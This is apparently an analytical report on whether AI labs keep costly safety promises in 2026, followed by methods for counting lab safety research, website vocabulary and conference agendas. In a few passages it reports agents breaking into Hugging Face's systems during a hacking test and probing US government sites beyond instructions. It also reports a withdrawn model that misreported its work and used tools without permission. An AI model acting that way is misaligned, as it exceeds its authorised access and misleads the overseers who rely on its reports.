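Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical danger level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra, its next flagship, might have reached this level for hacking. It was already dealing with the consequences of a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

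OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. By then it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The phased release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

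OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving a total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) cites experts who said the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, a tiny fraction of the company's planned spending. The new monitoring may cost more. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Monitoring is better evidence than a short pause because a company has to keep paying for it long after the announcement. But it is also easier to cut back quietly, and only insiders would notice.

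The delay to Astra is a decent case because the written promise came well before the decision. The two-week pause is a weaker case. OpenAI began it after its agents had broken into another company, and its monitoring had not previously covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. Almost any company would stop to fix a gap like that, whatever its safety framework said. The Astra delay is harder to explain as a repair because Astra was not involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

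Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Both companies were preparing for stock-market listings, so they made different decisions under similar commercial pressure. But they also had different models and evidence, and OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident.

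OpenAI's next delay involved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company would not release the model. It was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in a company statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

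OpenAI had made the relevant promise only weeks earlier, in general terms. Altman wrote in August that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that the next stage of AI would require a willingness to slow down when protections were insufficient. Neither statement includes a measurable safety standard that a model must meet. Outsiders can see that OpenAI withdrew the model, but they can't tell whether its rules required this or whether the company had sold an earlier model with similar results.

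OpenAI's loss from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was real but limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, notes that people had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, followed by two smaller models. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls its new frontier model. According to company figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI went between two and a half and seven weeks without a better flagship, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. It also lost whatever it had spent on training the withdrawn model, unless it reused the work.

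OpenAI had a good commercial reason to withdraw the model. Few businesses want an assistant that lies about its work and uses applications without permission, and one bad accident could have cost OpenAI more than losing a few weeks' sales. The timing was also convenient, because the next day AI executives were due to meet the president and Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference. The faults may well have justified the decision anyway, but a promise is only mildly tested when keeping it also serves the company's commercial interest.

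### Four endorsements of a slower pace

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four leading labs endorsed slower AI development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed in the evening, saying the direction was correct but the details needed work.

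These statements are new promises that cost nothing to make, and the costly decisions could only come later. They are also loose, because the four men did not agree on what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would greatly improve safety while giving up relatively little strategic advantage. He also applied a competitor clause to whole countries, limiting how far democracies could slow down to the size of their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, above all China.

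David Sacks, a former Trump official, supplied a test that evening when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition, or an election-season stunt. The midterm elections were 51 days away. The labs also could not easily blame the law for inaction. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported Altman's view that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

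OpenAI did several things that fit its endorsement. Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. This was its second halt in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Three days after the pause, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra.

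A White House order is an unlikely explanation for the pause, because Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Pressure from lawmakers is more plausible, since several were demanding action and OpenAI's agents had just been caught on government websites. The delayed listing is harder to interpret. It postpones access to investors' money, but it also postpones the disclosures public companies must make, and a company might wait simply because its finances aren't ready.

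OpenAI slowed only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, while the original plan was for GPT-6.1 to follow GPT-6 within four to eight weeks. Eleven weeks is still a short gap between flagship models. Brockman's choice of time-discounted revenue as the company's guiding measure is also hard to reconcile with endorsing a slower pace.

Anthropic gave METR the promised inside access and, in November, announced a pause on new releases. Musk and Hassabis named no specific steps in their endorsements. A scorer can't pass or fail SpaceXAI or Google DeepMind on promises that vague, and should record them as impossible to score.

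### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November Amodei announced in another essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. His reason was to make sure that safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Anthropic has said in its policy since July that it "would strongly consider pausing" in some situations where it has no duty to delay, and Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay. Neither statement obliged Anthropic to stop releasing models in November, so the decision looks like a voluntary step toward its promises.

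Nobody can yet say how much the pause on general release will cost Anthropic. The cost could be high, because the company's spending plans depend on rapid revenue growth. But Anthropic can still sell the models it has already released, and the pause does not by itself stop it from training new models, using them internally or offering them to selected partners. The cost will rise the longer the pause lasts and the more rivals release in the meantime.

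As with Mythos, a chip shortage or a wish to influence lawmakers could make such a pause attractive. The announcement is fairly credible as a statement of fact, since Anthropic has filed for a share offering and US law punishes companies that mislead investors. Anthropic's motive will be easier to judge when the pause ends. Resuming releases after describing new safeguards that outsiders can check would support its explanation, while resuming the week after a rival launches a stronger model would point to competition instead.

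### The cases side by side

| Decision | Earlier promise | Price of keeping it | What happened | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-term safety team, 2023–24 | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | Scarce chips | Reportedly far below 20%; team disbanded | No fixed yearly schedule |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Test before release | A delayed launch | One week of internal tests, by a whistleblower's account | A week may have been enough |
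| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, 2025 | Public report on each significant new model | Staff time, perhaps a short delay | Google's came three weeks late; OpenAI declined to write one | "Experimental" release; "not a frontier model" |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Contract worth up to $200 million, plus other business | Anthropic refused the new terms and lost the work | Liability, publicity |
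| Mythos, February to June 2026 | None specific to hacking | Part of a lead of several months | Only selected partners had access until June | Scarce chips, liability |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Stronger safeguards at the Critical level | Weeks of delay; monitoring equal to about 20% of the computing power it covers | Release began on 3 September | Repairs after the Hugging Face break-in |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Slow down if protections fall short | Up to seven weeks without a better flagship | Withdrawn; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | A faulty product, publicity |
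| Four labs' endorsements, 12 September 2026 | This was the promise | Nothing on the day | OpenAI and Anthropic took specific steps; the other two promised none | Avoiding regulation, the election |
| Anthropic's release pause, 30 November 2026 | Would "strongly consider pausing"; call for a slower pace | Unknown, and growing with time | Announced; too recent to judge | Scarce chips, influence on lawmakers |

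The Pentagon dispute is the strongest case here of a lab losing money to keep a promise, and the delay to GPT-6 Astra is probably the second strongest. The computing pledge would be the strongest case of a broken promise if OpenAI published the figures. The broken or doubtful promises are mostly older than the kept ones. Labs may have become more reliable, but they were also under much more public pressure in 2026, and the cases in the table are not a random sample.

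### Which decisions become public

Labs publicise the promises they keep. Amodei picked the nine decisions he cited in reply to a critic, and all of them reflect well on Anthropic. OpenAI promoted its August slowdown in *Pacing our model development*, an edition of its public-affairs newsletter that came with a video featuring its chief global affairs officer. These decisions were real, but a list of times a company kept a costly promise cannot show how often it broke one.

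Reporters have the opposite bias, since a broken promise is a better story than a kept one. They also depend on insiders who are willing to talk, as they did for the accounts of OpenAI's computing pledge and the GPT-4o tests. A lab whose staff are loyal, or afraid of losing their shares, may therefore seem more reliable than it is.

These biases do not simply cancel out. Suppose labs face twenty costly decisions in a year and keep their promises in ten. If the public hears about eight of the kept promises and three of the broken ones, the labs will seem to have kept 73% of their promises. If it hears about three kept and eight broken, the figure will be 27%. The true figure is 50%, but nobody outside the labs can correct the error without knowing how many decisions there were, and no full list of them exists. Such a list would have to include the routine delays that labs never announce and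 the launches where somebody raised a concern and lost the argument.

A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing which decisions to study before looking at the results. For example, they could record whether the safety report was out on launch day for every flagship model that the main labs released in a given year. This requires only public dates, and it would include the reports that came out on time and so never made the news. For each model that a lab has publicly placed above a danger threshold, they could also record when the required safeguards were ready and when the model went on sale.

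This method does not work for decisions about computing power or for launches that a lab cancelled in private. To assess those, someone with inside access would need the minutes of launch meetings and the records of who asked for chips and who got them. A lab that wanted credit for its costly decisions could give its embedded assessors that full record, including the times it decided to go ahead with a launch.

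## Counting what labs research and what they say in public

Outsiders learn about only a handful of decisions each year in which a lab sacrifices something significant, but labs publish papers and web articles all the time. Counting these publications over several years gives a rough measure of what a lab treats as important. Research is the better evidence, because a paper can take skilled people months and use computing power that a product team wanted, while adding the word "safety" to a web page takes almost no effort.

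### How the counting works

A keyword count measures attention by counting chosen words in a set of documents. Wilfley and colleagues used one to study OpenAI's vocabulary. The steps are simple, but most involve a choice.

1. Collect the documents and their dates. They used 424 articles from OpenAI's website and, separately, 180 research publications.
2. Clean the text. They put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and very common words, and reduced each word to its basic form, so that "risks" counts as "risk".
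3. Group the words into concepts. They did this by hand and ended up with 75 concepts. "Safe", "safety" and "safely", for example, count as one.
4. Count each concept year by year, then divide by the amount of text. (Their published table stops at the raw counts.)
5. Read some of the matches to check that the word means what it seems to mean.

The last step can catch serious mistakes. "Policy" appears 143 times in OpenAI's web articles from 2017, more than in any other year, but phrases such as "policy gradient" showed that OpenAI was mostly writing about reinforcement learning rather than regulation. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a model picks its next action. Some of the 2019 mentions of "safe" likewise come from the name of a technical platform, Safety Gym.

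A topic model groups documents or phrases by subject without being given the subjects in advance, so it can find ones that nobody thought to put on a keyword list. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) sorted 10,799 abstracts with several such methods. The simplest was k-means clustering.

1. Turn each abstract into a list of numbers, one per word. A word gets a high number if it is common in that abstract and rare in the others.
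2. Choose how many groups, or clusters, to make. They tried six, eight and ten.
3. Let the program place that many centre points among the abstracts. It assigns each abstract to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its abstracts, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Read the most typical words in each cluster and give it a name, such as "algorithmic fairness".

They also used a structural topic model, which treats each abstract as a mixture of topics, for example 70% privacy and 30% fairness, and estimates how the mixture differs between company and university authors. Wilfley and colleagues clustered phrases of two or three words instead of whole documents. They used a language model to represent each phrase as numbers, with similar meanings close together, and then grouped densely packed phrases using HDBSCAN, a program that determines the number of clusters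 from the data.

With all three methods, the computer forms the groups and the researchers name them. The names matter because readers usually see them and not the papers. A researcher could label a cluster of papers on unequal error rates "algorithmic fairness" or "model accuracy", and only the first sounds like ethics. As a safeguard, somebody can name the clusters without knowing which papers came from companies. Researchers can also vary the number of clusters and check that the result holds, as it did for Ahmed and colleagues.

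### Responsible-AI research up to 2022

Ahmed and colleagues combined five datasets and used these methods in a very large study of "responsible-AI research", their term for work on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. The papers they studied end in 2022, so the results are dated but still useful as a baseline for later counts.

| Dataset | Size | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers from companies with an AI patent, and from 100 leading universities | 679,919 and 5,265,419 | 2010–22 |
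| Papers at ten general AI conferences, and at three responsible-AI conferences | 106,012 and 851 | 2010–22 and 2018–22 |
| Papers containing any of more than 170 keywords suggested by experts | 36,022 | 2010–22 |
| Citations of research papers in US patents | 32,698,465 | 1947–2022 |
| AI patents | 141,770 | 1985–2018 |

The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort from examples, to find the responsible-AI papers among nearly six million. They checked 500 randomly selected papers by hand and found it 92.4% accurate. That figure offers limited reassurance because only about 0.2% of the papers ended up in the responsible-AI set they analysed. A random 500 from the whole collection would contain about one of them, and a program that rejected every paper would score over 99%. A keyword search and a language model gave the same broad result, which is more convincing, although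 the keyword search had its own faults, such as counting a paper on "proportional fairness" in WiFi networks.

Of the 519 companies that had published AI research, 34.5% had published at least one responsible-AI paper. Among the 100 companies and 100 universities with the most AI papers, the companies devoted a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates similar to those of elite universities. Between 2018 and 2022, company researchers co-authored a steady 20% to 23% of the papers at responsible-AI conferences, while their share at general AI conferences rose from 29% to 37%.

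The companies also covered fewer topics, concentrating on subjects such as algorithmic fairness and explainable AI (methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer). University researchers wrote more about moral questions, accountability and effects on society. The difference may exist because companies can use the technical subjects more easily in products, but it may also be because they employ more engineers than philosophers.

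Part of the difference may come from the sample. Ahmed and colleagues left out every paper that company and university researchers wrote together, which reduced the company side to 391 papers. Yet 25 of the 50 most-cited papers at the responsible-AI conferences had a company author, and 19 of those 25 also had authors from elsewhere. If companies do their more social research with universities, leaving out joint papers would make their research look narrower than it is.

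If companies build on responsible-AI research, their patents ought to cite it. US patents cited 88 responsible-AI papers from companies and 396 from universities, compared with 7,532 and 15,236 papers on other AI research. These counts need careful reading because there were also far fewer responsible-AI papers to cite. Among university papers, patents cited 2.6 on responsible AI for every 100 on other AI. Among company papers, they cited 1.2 for every 100. Ahmed and colleagues used 2.5 per 100 as a reference line when comparing how much institutions publish. If universities publish at roughly that rate, patents cite their responsible-AI papers about as often as their other AI papers.

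The separate set of AI patents cited only three responsible-AI papers from companies and 17 from universities. But those patents end in 2018, the first year of the study's responsible-AI conference papers, so most of the research came too late to be cited. Patents also don't capture some of what companies do with such research, such as IBM releasing its fairness toolkit for anyone to use, or a company deciding not to build something.

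### Counts from 2025 and 2026

A later count seems to give the opposite result. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

The studies' definitions explain much of the difference. Strauss and colleagues included alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and model testing, and companies publish a lot on both. The earlier study used a classifier trained on papers from ethics conferences. Companies can therefore publish relatively more than universities on safety and relatively less on ethics, and Strauss and colleagues found that ethics and bias were far more prominent in university research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro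 (2026) found that safety papers overtook ethics papers at ten conferences. They call such definitions the main design decision when a language model sorts the papers.

Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper by author, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Without this adjustment, a paper with one OpenAI employee among thirty authors would count as much as a paper written entirely at OpenAI.

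They then searched titles and abstracts for eight risky uses and effects of AI, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Dividing their counts by each group's total output (1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, after adjusting for authorship) shows in which areas the two groups differ. The table covers the five largest areas for companies or universities, except one on disclosure and one on commercial uses.

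| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

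Companies studied medicine and misinformation less than universities did, but gave twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy, where customers notice faults. Neither group wrote much about effects on behaviour, and Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. Their keywords for this subject included "persuasion" and "addictive" but not "manipulation", so they may have missed a few papers. They argue that companies have the best data on these harms, because they record how people use their products, but the least reason to publish what they find.

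The Future of Life Institute counts a narrower kind of research. Its list, which builds on one by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers published technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. It leaves out model cards and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
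| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. If the pace of the first five months of 2026 continued, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers that year, Google DeepMind 17 and OpenAI 12. Google DeepMind's total would be almost twice its 2025 total, but its projection is based on seven papers. The table also doesn't adjust for the size of the labs. Google is far larger than Anthropic, so its 40 papers probably took a smaller share of its resources than Anthropic's 46 did.

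Dividing a lab's safety publications by its total publications partly corrects for the lab's size. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried this with 86 posts from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, using a language model to classify them by their titles. Safety's share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Yet in the institute's list, the number of Anthropic's safety publications almost doubled between 2024 and 2025.

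Both results could be right if Anthropic's other publications grew even faster. The share may also be too low, because the count used Anthropic's main blog and the company publishes much of its alignment research on a separate one. Google DeepMind's share is hard to compare with the other two because its index includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots. I would trust the institute's count more as a measure of what Anthropic produced, but I wouldn't put much trust in either count as a measure of the company's priorities.

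In an older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. They also assessed companies' incentives to pursue each approach. This helps distinguish subjects that labs will soon take up from those they are likely to keep neglecting, which a count alone cannot do. In three areas, they found few or no papers and did not expect the incentives to improve much.

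### Research that stays inside the lab

All these counts miss unpublished work, and labs have commercial reasons to keep research private. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI research output fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to Fortune (2026). A lab that publishes less may therefore still be doing as much research as before.

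An embargo aimed at rivals should hold back more capability research than safety research, because a lab gives away more by explaining how to build a stronger model than by explaining how to test one. Safety's share of published papers would then rise even if the lab's mix of research stayed the same. This could explain the slight rise at Google DeepMind. For the same reason, safety probably makes up a smaller share of all the research labs do than of the research they publish.

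But labs can also have reasons to hold back safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports former researchers' claims that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety research. If the claims are accurate, the published research is smaller and more flattering to the models than the full body of work, and counting papers won't reveal that bias.

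A lab's paper count can also change because researchers switch employers. If a safety team moves to another lab, the first lab's count falls and the second's rises, even if neither lab has changed its priorities. Of the staff who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, according to figures from Zeki that Fortune reported.

Labs pay for some research that outside researchers publish. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year for outside safety research, and $7.5 million that OpenAI committed to a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The resulting papers count toward a lab's total only if one of its own researchers is an author. Assessors inside a lab could avoid most of these problems by counting staff and computing hours instead of papers.

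### The words on OpenAI's website

Words are easier to count than research because a company's website is public and dated. Wilfley and colleagues give yearly counts for nine words or phrases on OpenAI's website. OpenAI used some form of "safe" 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024, an almost elevenfold increase. But if the amount of text it published grew just as much, it used the word no more often per page in 2024 than in 2022.

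The table has no yearly totals for all the words on the site, so the example below uses the sum of the nine counts as a rough substitute. The other seven terms are "alignment", "benefit humanity", "governance", "policy", "responsible", "risk" and "trustworthy".

| Year | "Safe" | "Ethics" | All nine | "Safe" as a share | "Ethics" as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | 2 | 192 | 63% | 1.0% |
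| 2021 | 24 | 2 | 62 | 39% | 3.2% |
| 2022 | 64 | 0 | 195 | 33% | 0% |
| 2023 | 384 | 1 | 850 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 687 | 7 | 1,357 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 3 | 675 | 48% | 0.4% |

Measured this way, "safe" became about one and a half times as prominent between 2022 and 2024, rather than eleven times. It was even more prominent in 2019, partly because of Safety Gym. "Ethics" appeared most often in 2024, but its share was highest in 2021, when it appeared twice.

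The substitute is imperfect because every extra "safe" also raises the total, which makes the increase look smaller than it would if measured against all the text on the site. A repeat of the study would do better to divide by the total number of words. But comparisons within a single year don't need a divisor, and in 2024 OpenAI used "safe" 98 times as often as "ethics", a gap too large for any plausible correction to close.

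The count for 2025 covers only seven months. "Safe" seems to fall by more than half, from 687 to 322, but scaling the 2025 count to a full year gives about 552, a fall of 20%. This assumes that OpenAI publishes at an even rate, and a large launch in the autumn could easily make the estimate wrong. The share, which doesn't need adjusting for the partial year, fell only from 51% to 48%.

The articles seem to discuss ethics even less than the word counts suggest. Of the 16 articles (3.8% of the total) that use any form of the word "ethics", 11 use it only once. The article with the most mentions announces a new chief compliance officer, and the word appears only because he had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. Tags can also change after publication. *Planning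 for AGI and beyond* was first tagged "Safety & Alignment" and is now tagged only "Safety".

The word appears more often in OpenAI's research, in 31 of 180 publications (17.2%). Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic readers expect some mention of ethics and that outside co-authors encourage it. Length probably matters too, since any given word is more likely to appear in a long paper than in a short web article. Of the 30 publications they examined closely, 24 used the word three times or fewer. Two of the three with the most mentions had outside co-authors, but so did 13 of the 30 overall, so this is weak evidence that co-authors make a difference.

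OpenAI clearly prefers the word "safety", but this does not show that it cares less about ethics, because a company can change its vocabulary without changing its concerns. An article about discrimination in hiring deals with an ethical problem even if it never uses the word "ethics". Counting mentions of particular harms, such as discrimination, surveillance or low pay for data workers, would be a fairer test than counting uses of that word.

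Wilfley and colleagues argue that the vocabulary itself matters, because talking about "safety" favours technical staff and compliance work and pushes social scientists and affected communities to the edge. That is plausible, but who has influence inside a company can't be judged from its website. OpenAI also hardly uses the word "ethics", so their finding of ethics washing makes sense only if talking about "safety" helps its reputation in the same way, which word counts can't show.

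OpenAI's vocabulary may not be typical either. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies had publicly acknowledged each of 24 AI risks. They searched 539 documents, had a language model code the relevant passages, and checked every result by hand. A company gets the same credit whether it acknowledges a risk once or a hundred times, which avoids some of the problems of word counts. But a company with more documents still has more chances to get credit.

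Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. This is nearly the reverse of what the word counts suggest about OpenAI. The sample leaves out developers not listed on a stock market, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two studies describe different companies. Listed companies also have a legal reason to mention discrimination, because people can already sue over it.

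Almost none of the 200 companies acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although the experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted ranked it among the most severe risks. A company has little to gain by telling shareholders that competition is making it careless, so even if its executives recognise the danger, they are unlikely to disclose it in the annual report.

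## Measuring what research conferences and industry events discuss

A lab writes its own website and annual report, but it has much less control over a research conference, where reviewers choose the papers, or a trade event, where the organisers choose the speakers. Critics often complain that AI events used to discuss ethics and now discuss capabilities and markets. Anyone with several years of programmes can check this by measuring agenda share, the proportion of an event's papers, sessions or speaking time given to one subject.

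### How to measure an agenda

1. Choose events that recur, and note the years they skip. NAACL, a conference on language technology, did not take place in 2020 or 2023, so a total that includes it dips in those years for no interesting reason.
2. Collect the programme for every year. Trade events often replace last year's website with this year's, so the researcher may need archived copies.
3. Decide what to count. Titles are the easiest to collect but reveal the least. Abstracts reveal more. Minutes on the main stage give a keynote more weight than a talk in a side room.
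4. Define each subject before coding, with rulings on borderline cases, and have a second person or model code a sample separately.
5. Divide the number of items on the subject by the number of all items coded.
6. Compare the years, and check whether a new rule or track could explain a jump.

The count and the share can move in opposite directions. Suppose a trade conference grows like this:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
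|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 200 | 500 |
| Ethics sessions | 12 | 20 |
| Ethics as a share of sessions | 6% | 4% |
| Main-stage minutes | 600 | 900 |
| Main-stage minutes on ethics | 60 | 45 |
| Ethics as a share of main-stage time | 10% | 5% |

The organiser can truthfully announce two-thirds more ethics sessions, and a critic can truthfully reply that ethics has lost a third of its share of the programme and half its share of the main stage. If the organiser also starts a separate ethics forum with 40 sessions in 2026, the two events together have 60 ethics sessions out of 540, or 11%, and the decline in ethics' share of sessions becomes a large increase. The researcher therefore has to decide whether a spin-off belongs to the original event before calculating anything, and should publish the counts as well as the shares.

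### Ethics in the titles of AI papers

The best-known early count is by Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*. They searched for 28 ethics-related words, such as "accountability", "privacy" and "unemployment", in the titles of 110,108 conference and journal papers dating back to the early 1980s. They left out "control", which in robotics usually refers to control systems, and "social", which mostly appeared in "social networks", then removed the remaining false matches by hand. For comparison, they also counted classical technical terms such as "planning" and fashionable ones such as "deep learning".

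Ethics words were rare in paper titles at the six leading AI and robotics conferences, averaging at most about one match for every 83 titles over any five-year period. Attention to ethics seemed to be increasing at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, but there was no clear trend at the other four. Fashionable technical terms had become more common since the early 2010s without a comparable rise in ethics words, and the gap was even wider at the robotics conferences.

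Their yearly figures include real cases of the problem in the worked example. NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, had one match in 2002 and three in 2017, but its rate fell from 0.005 to 0.004 per title because the conference had grown. AAAI had six matches in 2008 and twelve in 2016, at the same rate. The next year its rate fell by about 40%, with only four fewer matches. When the counts are this small, a change in one conference's rate from year to year is weak evidence of a trend.

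Prates and colleagues also checked whether titles were a fair sample of the papers' contents. Where they had abstracts, an ethics word in the abstract also appeared in the title 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for other words. Counting titles should therefore miss proportionately fewer ethics words than technical ones, and switching to abstracts should widen the gap between them, which supports their conclusion. But the 11.5% figure also implies that abstracts contain many times more ethics words than titles do, which is hard to reconcile with the almost identical match rates they report for titles and abstracts at AAAI and NIPS.

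The word list is a bigger weakness. It includes "secure" and "security" but not "fairness", "discrimination" or "transparency", which were already central to AI ethics by 2017. It probably also produced false matches in the journals. The table gives 0.32 matches per title for one group of AI journals in 1992, which would make ethics a leading subject in research on neural networks and fuzzy logic, and that is unlikely. The low rates at the conferences are more believable, but they measure the use of 28 words that some papers on ethics don't use.

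Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) extended the series to 2019 with data from the same researchers. The number of titles with ethics words had more than doubled since 2015, but the average number of such words per title remained low, so either finding alone would be misleading.

Prates and colleagues looked only at main tracks and conceded that the results for workshops might differ. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference. Organisers can add one on a new subject without changing what the main conference accepts, so a count of main-track titles would miss it.

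### When a conference changes its rules

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement on the broader impact of their research, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The statement did not count towards the page limit. A count of ethics keywords in full papers would therefore have jumped that year, even if researchers had become no more interested in ethics.

Broader impact statements are more useful for studying how researchers write about harm when they are required to. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) examines a sample of 300. It records whether authors described consequences as good or bad, how specific and certain they were, and which areas they mentioned, such as privacy, labour and the environment. Some authors also recommended ways to reduce the harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all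 1,898 statements and adds where the authors worked, so researchers can use it to compare companies with universities.

Even good statements would be weak evidence of concern, since NeurIPS gave authors little guidance. An earlier survey found that authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wanted examples. The guidance did include a note for theoretical work whose authors foresaw no effect on society, so a short statement might reflect an abstract subject rather than a careless author. Learning whether the requirement changed anyone's research would require comparing the projects authors chose before and after it, or asking them whether writing the statement led them to drop or alter a project.

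Smaller changes can also make it hard to compare what a conference discusses from year to year. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) lists many of them. In 2018 NeurIPS treated fairness as one application among several, but from 2020 it listed the social aspects of machine learning, including safety, fairness and privacy, as a separate topic. AAAI has had a special track on AI for social impact since 2019. Under a new heading, authors can submit papers that they might previously have sent elsewhere or described differently.

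Computer security offers a parallel. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) counts keywords in papers from four leading security conferences between 2000 and 2024 and finds more on ethics in recent years. Papers on botnets, networks of hijacked computers, became less common after about 2012. In the late 2000s, botnet papers at most of the conferences hardly mentioned ethics, but in several later years many of the remaining ones discussed it. Ethics can therefore become more prominent within a subject while the subject shrinks, and a single share for the whole conference would hide one of the two changes.

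### The count up to 2025

Silva and Oduro extend the series to 2025 with a different method. They collected 69,344 main-track papers from seven technical conferences and three ethics conferences, starting in 2020. After dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract, they had a language model sort the remaining 69,290 by title and abstract. A first pass kept 8,374 papers that might be about ethics or safety. A second pass removed those that mentioned the subject only in passing, leaving 6,408.

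| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
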